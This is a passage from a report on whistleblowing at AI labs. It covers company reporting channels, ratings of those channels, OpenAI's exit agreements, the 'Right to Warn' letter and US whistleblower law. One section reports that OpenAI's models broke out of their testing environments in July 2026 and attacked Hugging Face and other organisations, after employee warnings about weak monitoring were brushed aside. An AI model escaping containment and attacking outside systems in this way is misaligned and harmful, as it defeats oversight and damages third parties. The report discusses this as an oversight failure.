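|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Any good-faith concern about harm | Compliance | Compliance may escalate | Contractors; former staff where EU law requires |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety rules | Breaches of those rules | Responsible Scaling Officer, as of December 2025 | No separate channel found | Both |
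| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Broad, by its own account | Ethics officer, legal staff and others | Yes, by its own account | Both, with fewer channels |
| Meta | Summary in code of conduct | AI procedure in development | Governance body and two AI executives, under the planned procedure | No separate channel found | Both, by its own account |
| SpaceX (xAI) | None | Violations of the law | Managers, legal staff or human resources, as of late 2025 | None listed | Not stated |

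Four of the five companies allow anonymous reports, and Meta will under its planned procedure, but xAI described no technical means of hiding a reporter's identity. California law now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, which it does not rate, as an example of a company that publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. AIWI has found no comparable figures from the leading labs. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and has informally shared some information about its use with the evaluator METR. Without regular figures, an employee can't tell whether few reports means that there are few problems or that nobody trusts the system.

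### Does a call to a nonprofit count?

None of these channels would have covered the calls to Harris and Raskin in January 2023. OpenAI now lets staff report to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first. It lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to anyone else as misconduct. An employee who described an unreleased model to a nonprofit could therefore be reported to the same Compliance team that handles safety concerns.

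In an appendix on the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect people who go to the media or civil society groups. That protection applies only in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or earlier reports have led to no action.

The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI whether it protected disclosures to outsiders, such as journalists and civil society groups, if internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full", then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The note describes narrower protection than the answer, so it is the safer guide for anyone thinking of calling a nonprofit.

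### Independent ratings of the policies

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to persuade the labs to publish their policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed its appeal. The campaign page, *AI Companies*, places a company at Level 0 if it discloses that it has a policy, Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and Level 2 if it publishes evidence of how the system performs. That evidence might include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many employees leave after making a report. At first only OpenAI had reached Level 1. After Anthropic published its policy, four of the six companies remained at Level 0, and none had reached Level 2.

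The levels measure only openness, but AIWI also assessed the quality of OpenAI's 2024 policy by comparing it with the European Union's whistleblowing rules and Transparency International's standards. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. They made 13 recommendations. AIWI found that OpenAI's revised policy of January 2026 significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the assessment, so the campaign may be only partly responsible for the changes.

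AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was of executives and the legal department. It also warned that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. Most American employment contracts let employers dismiss people at will, and a policy doesn't automatically override them.

The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For whistleblowing, its staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether a policy protects former employees and whether people who report concerns can appeal. They drew the criteria mainly from international standards and European law, and gave zero where they had no information. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works and for checking for retaliation over at least a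 year after an investigation.

Some of the scores are questionable. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. The overall score appears to be an average of five category scores, and changing this zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google received zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute that it did. The gaps between the top three are therefore too small to rank them reliably. xAI's low score is harder to attribute to scoring problems like these, but it rests on 2025 answers because the company did not respond to the 2026 survey.

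Companies also score higher under this method if they describe themselves well. Google scored higher than OpenAI even though OpenAI has published its whole policy and Google has not. A separate panel of seven experts graded each company's governance more broadly, considering its policies, legal structure and past treatment of critics. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F.

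Neither rating measures whether employees trust the channels. AIWI interviewed current and former lab staff and contractors, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. One person it surveyed expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI's summary gives no sample size, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. But even one training system that notifies managers could discourage employees from finding out how to report a problem.

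### The complaints to OpenAI's board in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, before OpenAI had its Integrity Line, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati took complaints about Altman to the board. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Many of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

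Sutskever was a director, so he could easily reach the others, but he testified that he had considered acting for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. An ordinary researcher would not have known whom to approach or when.

Secrecy protected the complaint but made it harder to check. Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand information from Murati and had not verified it with the people involved. An investigator could have interviewed them, but Altman would then probably have heard about the memo before the directors reached a decision.

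The executives' complaints succeeded when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they needed the support of employees and investors to make the decision last.

It's less clear how far the complaints were about safety. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. The firm also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The finding about safety is hard to reconcile with reports that the GPT-4 test in India contributed to the decision, and with Murati's later testimony about how Altman had described a safety approval. A director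 might have seen such episodes as evidence of dishonesty without thinking the models were dangerous, which would explain some of the difference.

### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

In a more recent case, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives some months before July 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on the emails, which the newspaper's journalists had seen. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to measure their capabilities or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

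In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

The two employees got a reply, which is more than many people who raise concerns can expect, although The New York Times wrote that the executives had ignored them. The reply, however, was about the release date. The executives apparently understood the concern and decided that the schedule mattered more, so a hotline that guaranteed a prompt answer would not have helped.

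OpenAI's current policy might not have helped either. It lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, so the employees could have gone to Compliance. But Compliance would have asked whether the right people were deciding with enough information. The executives had already read the emails, so Compliance could have closed the case without anyone judging whether the monitoring was adequate. It could also have sent the question to the board's safety committee, which would have been better. It is unclear whether either employee went to Compliance.

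凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Outside researchers who had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages and code said the company at first dismissed them too, which suggests that the problem was not limited to the two emails.

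The evidence that the employees were right is fairly good. In August, Sabin (2026) reported on OpenAI's technical account of the breach in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the episode, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. A breach is easier to detect in a replay, because engineers know what they are looking for. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the monitoring the employees wanted would have given OpenAI time to act.

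By then, members of Congress had asked OpenAI about the breach. On 31 August the company replied to a letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, without mentioning the employees' warning. Congress learned of the warning from a newspaper a month later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats, including Casar, pointed out the omission in a second letter on 29 October. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November.

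### Evidence from other industries

Internal reporting systems can work. The largest study of them, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less when they had them. Many reports may therefore be a good sign, because it means managers hear about problems while they can still fix them.

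The correlation in the study does not show that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits also reflect only the misconduct that someone outside the company has noticed. The data came from NAVEX, so every company in the sample had chosen to buy a reporting system. The biggest limitation for AI labs is that most of the risks employees worry about have not yet led to any fine or lawsuit, and some would not involve breaking the law. A reporting system that works well for catching fraud might work much less well for deciding whether a model is safe to test.

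AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the losses. The true share is probably lower, because EQS sells reporting software and companies can only estimate losses they know about.

The evidence on retaliation is more worrying. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to its 2021 report. But AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

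The second figure sounds worse than it is, because most whistleblowers report internally first and would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. Suppose that 75 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally first, and that companies retaliate against 20 of the 100. If 19 of those 20 had reported internally, the risk is about 25% (19 in 75) for internal reporters and 4% (1 in 25) for the others, a ratio of about six to one. The real ratio could be quite different, since the two SEC figures describe different groups of people. Some of the difference in risk also arises because a company can't punish an employee it hasn't identified.

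The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer first. This advice is sensible for someone reporting fraud by an executive, but less suited to a researcher who thinks a test needs better monitoring. A colleague could fix the monitoring the same day, while a regulator might take months to understand the problem.

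AI labs could at least publish figures on how well their internal reporting systems work. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four voluntary commitments to the American government. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, writes that one of them was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

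Koch thinks the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. How well that works depends partly on a company's safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. OpenAI had safety staff when the two employees sent their emails, but an internal team can do little if it reports to executives who set the release date and can overrule it.

An outside auditor could be more useful, because an executive with a release date to meet cannot simply order it to drop a question. Its usefulness would depend largely on what it is allowed to see and publish. Outside experts already test many models before release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it must approve what they publish from the pre-release period and has the final say over its own reports. Google DeepMind likewise writes its own summaries of outside tests. If the new auditors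 work on similar terms, the public may still learn only what the companies choose to disclose.

Employees would also need to be free to speak to the auditors without first asking permission. Koch, who helps lead AIWI, and his two co-authors doubt that employees can, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the signing in a dispute over information shared with outsiders. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Whoever is right, a careful employee will want written permission before telling the auditors anything confidential. The auditors would also need to see complaints sent directly to executives, because the two employees gave their warning in emails that may never have reached the hotline.

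## Confidentiality agreements and the call for a right to warn

People who work at AI labs sign contracts that limit what they can tell outsiders, some when they join and some when they leave. In a confidentiality agreement, also known as a non-disclosure agreement, the employee promises not to reveal company secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism of the company, and it can apply even when the criticism relies only on public facts.

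A former researcher who writes that a lab's published safety policy is too weak could breach a non-disparagement agreement, but not a confidentiality agreement, because the criticism reveals no secret. Telling a friend how well an unreleased model performed could breach a confidentiality agreement, even though it is praise.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the evaluator METR, thinks confidentiality agreements do more than non-disparagement clauses to keep people quiet. In a comment reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, she points out that confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism based on what the critic saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only when the critic uses public information. She is probably right about the calls Harris describes, since the callers were discussing an unreleased model. But a broad non-disparagement clause would also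 have covered open criticism such as Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and it still bound him after he resigned in April 2024. As he left, the company asked him to sign more paperwork, including a non-disparagement clause. He later wrote that the documents and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused.

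Vested equity is the shares, or similar rights, that an employee has already earned by staying at a company long enough. At a start-up, it can be worth far more than the employee's salary. A company that wants a departing employee's silence would normally have to offer something extra in return, but OpenAI offered to let departing employees keep the vested equity they already had.

Kokotajlo estimated that his shares, worth about $1.7 million, made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more. He told the company that he could not sign the agreement because he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

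Signing also carried a risk. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about the agreements, people who signed became personally liable for any later harm they caused to the company's finances or reputation. The liability had no upper limit, so one critical blog post could in principle have cost its writer more than they owned. Barnes, who signed, has since had legal advice that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable, especially if read so strictly. But few people would want to test this in court against a company with far more money for lawyers.

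These terms became public on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The article reported that the agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content, uninterested or bound by the agreement. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy.

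Five days later Vox published a second report, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI insisted on the deadline. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

A third former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he might be unable to sell it. OpenAI was a private company, valued at about $80 billion, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former employees sell. Someone excluded from every tender offer might hold shares worth millions of dollars and never receive any of that money. OpenAI could make this threat and still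 truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Altman apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter that set out the 60-day rule.

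The signatures don't prove that either man had read the terms, since executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare for them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival, and filed the declaration with a brief that 12 former OpenAI employees submitted in Musk's lawsuit. He had a possible motive to criticise Altman, but also a strong reason to be careful about what he told a court.

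### What OpenAI changed

By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Piper has said that Ilya Sutskever had one, and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had left OpenAI to found the company, probably did too. The exception may therefore have left some of the best-informed critics still bound by their clauses.

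The emails that carried out the promise varied. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received one releasing him from the clause. He still believed he could not say so publicly, because he had also promised not to reveal that the clause existed, so he wrote back to ask for permission. Other people learned only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because a company can change its intentions. Barnes noted the further problem that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties.

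In practice, OpenAI seems to have released most former employees from their agreements. Piper had spoken to about six of them before the change, and all later told her that they had been released. They were not an obvious group for the company to favour, which makes it less likely that it released only a chosen few. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees for free, later referred to its restoration.

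Former employees still depended on OpenAI to sell their equity. Zvi quotes a CNBC report that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity each, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI's documents also let it buy back a former employee's holding at "fair market value" at any time. That worried people who had told the tax authorities, when they received their units, that the market value was zero. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing, and that it expected former employees to go on selling at the same price as everyone else. This statement did not give them a contractual right to do so, and a person with most of their savings in OpenAI might still hesitate to criticise it.

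### The limits the law already set

Even at its strictest, an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop every disclosure. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, so it covers private companies such as OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones.

A contract can break this rule without banning reports outright. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower reward, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Those rewards can reach 30% of the money the SEC collects, so waiving them removes a large incentive to report.

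The rule's main limit for an AI lab employee is the kind of wrongdoing it covers. An employee could report possible fraud if a lab told investors that it tested every model and then skipped a test. But the SEC might have nothing to investigate if the lab had a dangerous model and told investors the truth about it.

A federal law of 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, deals with the secrets themselves. An employee who reveals a trade secret is immune from liability under trade secret law if three conditions hold:

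- The employee reveals it in confidence.
- The recipient is a government official or a lawyer.
- The only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

An employee could therefore give a regulator confidential test results as evidence that the lab had lied to investors. Giving the same results to a newspaper or a nonprofit campaigner would not qualify. Giving them to an official would also not qualify if the employee found them frightening but did not suspect that anyone had broken the law.

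California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, adds its own rules. Since 2022, a separation agreement there cannot stop an employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause must say so. The employer must also allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. A seven-day deadline normally includes five business days, so the deadlines Vox described may have met the minimum, though the law also requires the time to be reasonable. Another California law forbids employers to stop staff from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government. The state began only in January 2026 to restrict contracts that would stop certain safety staff at AI labs from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities when no law has been broken.

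In 2024, then, these rules protected an employee who suspected lawbreaking much better than one who thought a lawful product might be catastrophic.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint their clients had filed. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), they wanted a federal investigation of the company's contracts. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive their rights to whistleblower rewards. The SEC later fined Foot Locker for requiring such waivers.

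These allegations were legally more serious than the ones in Vox, because a clause that makes an employee ask permission before talking to the SEC defeats the purpose of the rule. A clause that stops a former employee from criticising a company on social media may be harsh but still lawful.

The whistleblowers also gave the letter to the office of Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, which shared a copy with the Associated Press. In the agency's report, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Grassley says that OpenAI's practices appear to have a "chilling effect" on the right to speak up. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the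 company had allowed it. The number of requests would have helped to show whether the consent clause had any practical effect. If there were none, it could mean that employees had nothing to report or that they did not want to identify themselves to OpenAI by asking.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any charges against OpenAI over the agreements, though it usually keeps its investigations confidential and may have opened one. OpenAI's current policy lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company first, which the complaint said the old contracts had prevented.

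### The open letter and its four principles

On 4 June 2024, after the Vox reports and before the letter to the SEC, 13 current and former lab employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to do so, and all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the open letter.

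The signatories argue that AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, including how well their safeguards work. The companies have little obligation to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons not to. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they write, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements allow those employees to raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring them.

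The signatories say ordinary whistleblower protection does not solve this problem, because it focuses on illegal activity and no law yet covers many of the risks they fear. Lessig made the same point in an article for CNN, arguing that employees' right to report a crime doesn't help them if being unsafe isn't a crime.

The letter calls for companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce non-disparagement agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and it would not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. This principle responds directly to Vox's reporting on OpenAI.

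Under the second principle, a company would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". Because the anonymity would be verifiable, employees would not have to trust the company's promise that it cannot identify them. An independent organisation would help when the board is loyal to the chief executive and no regulator has authority over the risk.

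Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns about risks with the public as well as the board and regulators, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. If OpenAI had adopted this principle by January 2023, an employee could have told Harris that the company was moving too fast. It is less clear whether the employee could have told him what GPT-4 could do, because OpenAI could have claimed the unreleased model's abilities as a trade secret.

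The fourth principle, which goes furthest, would commit a company not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accept that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public.

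### Would it give employees too much freedom?

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It did not say whether it would adopt the principles. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, responded at greater length on social media. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but he thought the principle on confidential information would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. Secrets from a frontier lab can be dangerous in themselves. He also said that lab leaders had long let staff discuss their worries about AI risk publicly, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. He argued that if product teams came to expect leaks, they would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings, and the researchers would know less about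 the risks they were supposed to prevent.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with the last point. She said colleagues had invited her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they did not want to launch something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome an internal critic, but it doesn't fully answer Achiam, who worried about people who would take confidential information outside the company.

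The signatories asked for less than "carte blanche", since they accepted that employees should first use an adequate process where one exists. But no lab had a process that met their description in June 2024, so if a company had adopted the principle then, its employees could have gone straight to the public. The letter also doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee who has lost an argument about a launch may sincerely disagree with managers about whether the process failed.

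William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the signatories, replied that the aim was to get companies to create a process that people would use. A company has little reason to create one if it faces no consequences for not doing so, and the freedom to go public is meant to supply that pressure. This is a good argument for having some fallback, but the fallback creates pressure only if companies expect employees to use it, and Achiam thought that expectation would damage trust.

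Zvi, who supports the other three principles, thinks the one on confidential information goes too far and that no company's promise not to retaliate would be credible anyway. He distinguishes between dismissing an employee, taking their equity and suing them for damages, and considers protection from lawsuits the most reasonable request. The distinction is useful because a company can hardly be expected to keep trusting someone who has published its secrets, even for good reasons, but it doesn't need to ruin that person financially.

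Achiam and the signatories would disagree less if employees could take their concerns to a trusted recipient outside the company. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, proposes a government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. Companies would also benefit, because an official trained to handle sensitive material is less likely than a reporter to let trade secrets reach a competitor. Both sides could probably accept such an office, but it would help only if it had the expertise to understand the reports it received and the power to act on them.

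### Where were the allegations?

Platformer complained that people who sign letters like this one rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like. It predicted that readers would see in the letter what they already believed. The signatures would reassure people worried about AI that insiders take the danger seriously, while sceptics would see another alarming claim without evidence.

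The letter's purpose was to ask for rules, and it contains no specific accusation against any company. People can support a rule without having a complaint of their own. Nanda, for example, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AI as capable as people should have to earn the public's trust, and he wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

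Hilton gave a hypothetical example to show why the rules were needed. OpenAI had published a thorough framework for testing dangerous capabilities, but the teams carrying it out might have too little time. An employee who saw this would have no one to tell except the company, because breaking a voluntary commitment is not a crime.

Five weeks later, the press reported a case close to Hilton's example. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report of 12 July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. According to Grassley's summary, the episode prompted several current and former employees to speak out. Some of the signatories may therefore have had a particular case in mind in June without mentioning it.

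This and Microsoft's later admission about the test in India both support their explanation that confidentiality kept the letter vague. They do not show that there was similar evidence for every fear behind the letter. Sceptics also have a reason to want the agreements relaxed, because confidentiality can hide how little evidence there is for a warning.

### What the labs have adopted

By late 2026 no leading lab appears to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI has done the most about non-disparagement because it had the most to change. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some separation agreements, some of which forbade the employee to mention the clause. In October 2024 it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This promise does not abolish the clauses, but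 it covers the letter's request about criticism.

None of the five companies offers the full reporting route the letter called for, which would give anonymous access to the board, a regulator and an independent expert body. Anonymity also doesn't determine who reads the report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic published its policy, objected that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would have to defend the company against the same complaint.

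| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism over risks | Largely, except for mutual agreements | Yes, for safety concerns | No public commitment found | No public commitment found | No public commitment found |
| Anonymous route to board, regulators and independent experts | Partly: anonymous hotline, no independent body | Partly: anonymous reports, no independent body | Partly, by its own account | Partly, in development | Barely |
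| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Disputed | Partly, judging by practice | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No | No public commitment found | No public commitment found | No public commitment found | No public commitment found |

A culture of open criticism is the hardest of these to assess from documents. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported Coxon's warning in September 2026 while working at Anthropic, which suggests that senior staff there felt free to say alarming things, though junior staff may feel differently. OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote openly about the risks that month, but the disputed dismissal of three safety researchers soon afterwards may have made their colleagues more cautious.

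OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised public disclosure as misconduct, which is close to the opposite of the letter's principle on last resorts. The companies have changed most where they had little to lose. They would lose much more by giving up control over confidential information, which is also where the signatories' case is weakest. Legislators may settle some of these disagreements, since several bills would void contracts that stop employees from reporting dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that such protections have proved less controversial than expected, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation.

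### Where insiders can now get advice

Employees with doubts now have options besides the company's own channels and a friend with a large audience. When the letter came out, Hilton directed people to the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for employees who are thinking of speaking up. Other organisations have since begun to specialise in AI.

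AIWI runs a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without including confidential details. For example, a researcher could ask whether a certain kind of test is normally necessary before a release, without naming the model or the lab. This suits insiders who aren't sure there is a problem, as is common among employees who see only part of a project. The Information reports that a company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

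Psst, a nonprofit that works with people in technology and government, offers an encrypted "safe" where insiders can leave information. Its legal team can look for other deposits about the same problem and put the depositors in touch, so that they don't have to come forward alone. Similar accounts from two people who didn't know about each other are also better evidence than a single account, though a match is less convincing if both people heard the same office rumour.

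The National Whistleblower Center explains the law to whistleblowers in every industry, campaigns for stronger protection and helps people find a lawyer. It is most useful to someone who suspects fraud or another breach of the law, for which rewards and formal reporting programmes exist. An employee who fears that a lawful model may be dangerous has fewer places to report that concern.

Attorney-client privilege can keep some of these conversations secret in court. It generally protects a confidential conversation in which someone seeks legal advice from a lawyer, even if they never hire that lawyer, but it does not automatically cover everyone who works for an organisation that employs lawyers. An expert who answers a technical question for AIWI isn't giving legal advice, so it is safer for an insider to assume that privilege does not apply and to leave out confidential details. Material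 sent to Psst's lawyers for legal advice is more likely to be privileged, as is a conversation with a lawyer whom the National Whistleblower Center recommends. A casual message to the center's staff may not be. With any of these groups, it is safer to ask about privilege before describing the problem.

Attorney-client privilege covers what an employee tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a company can still ask the employee under oath what happened at a meeting they discussed with the lawyer. Privilege also doesn't make a general fear a legally protected report. But trade secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer when the employee suspects lawbreaking, so an employee can often show a lawyer evidence that they could not safely show anyone else.

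Harris and Raskin could offer their callers none of this in January 2023. Neither was acting as a lawyer, so if a company had sued, a court might have ordered them to name the people who called. They had no duty to put a caller's interests ahead of their own campaign, though nothing suggests they treated anyone badly. They could offer publicity and contacts in Washington, which the callers apparently wanted and a lawyer alone might not have provided. An insider today could see a lawyer first, work out which facts are safe to share, and then call a campaigner.

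## What United States law protects today

United States law protects a disclosure only if it covers the person making the disclosure, the subject and the recipient, and the person has enough reason to believe the disclosure is true. A disclosure that fails one of these conditions is normally unprotected. For example, an employee who takes good evidence of a crime to a newspaper can meet the other three conditions and still have no protection, because the law does not cover the newspaper as a recipient.

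No single federal law sets these conditions for everyone who works at a private company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but not private-sector workers who do the same. Federal laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception. Koch and his co-authors are campaigning for a new federal law, so they have a reason to stress the gaps, but the texts of the existing laws support their description.

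| Law | Who can report | What about | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct it |
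| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees and contractors of publicly traded companies | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | A superior, a federal agency or Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of public or private companies | Suspected breaches of securities law | The SEC |

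All five laws use the reasonable-belief standard, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

### California's general law

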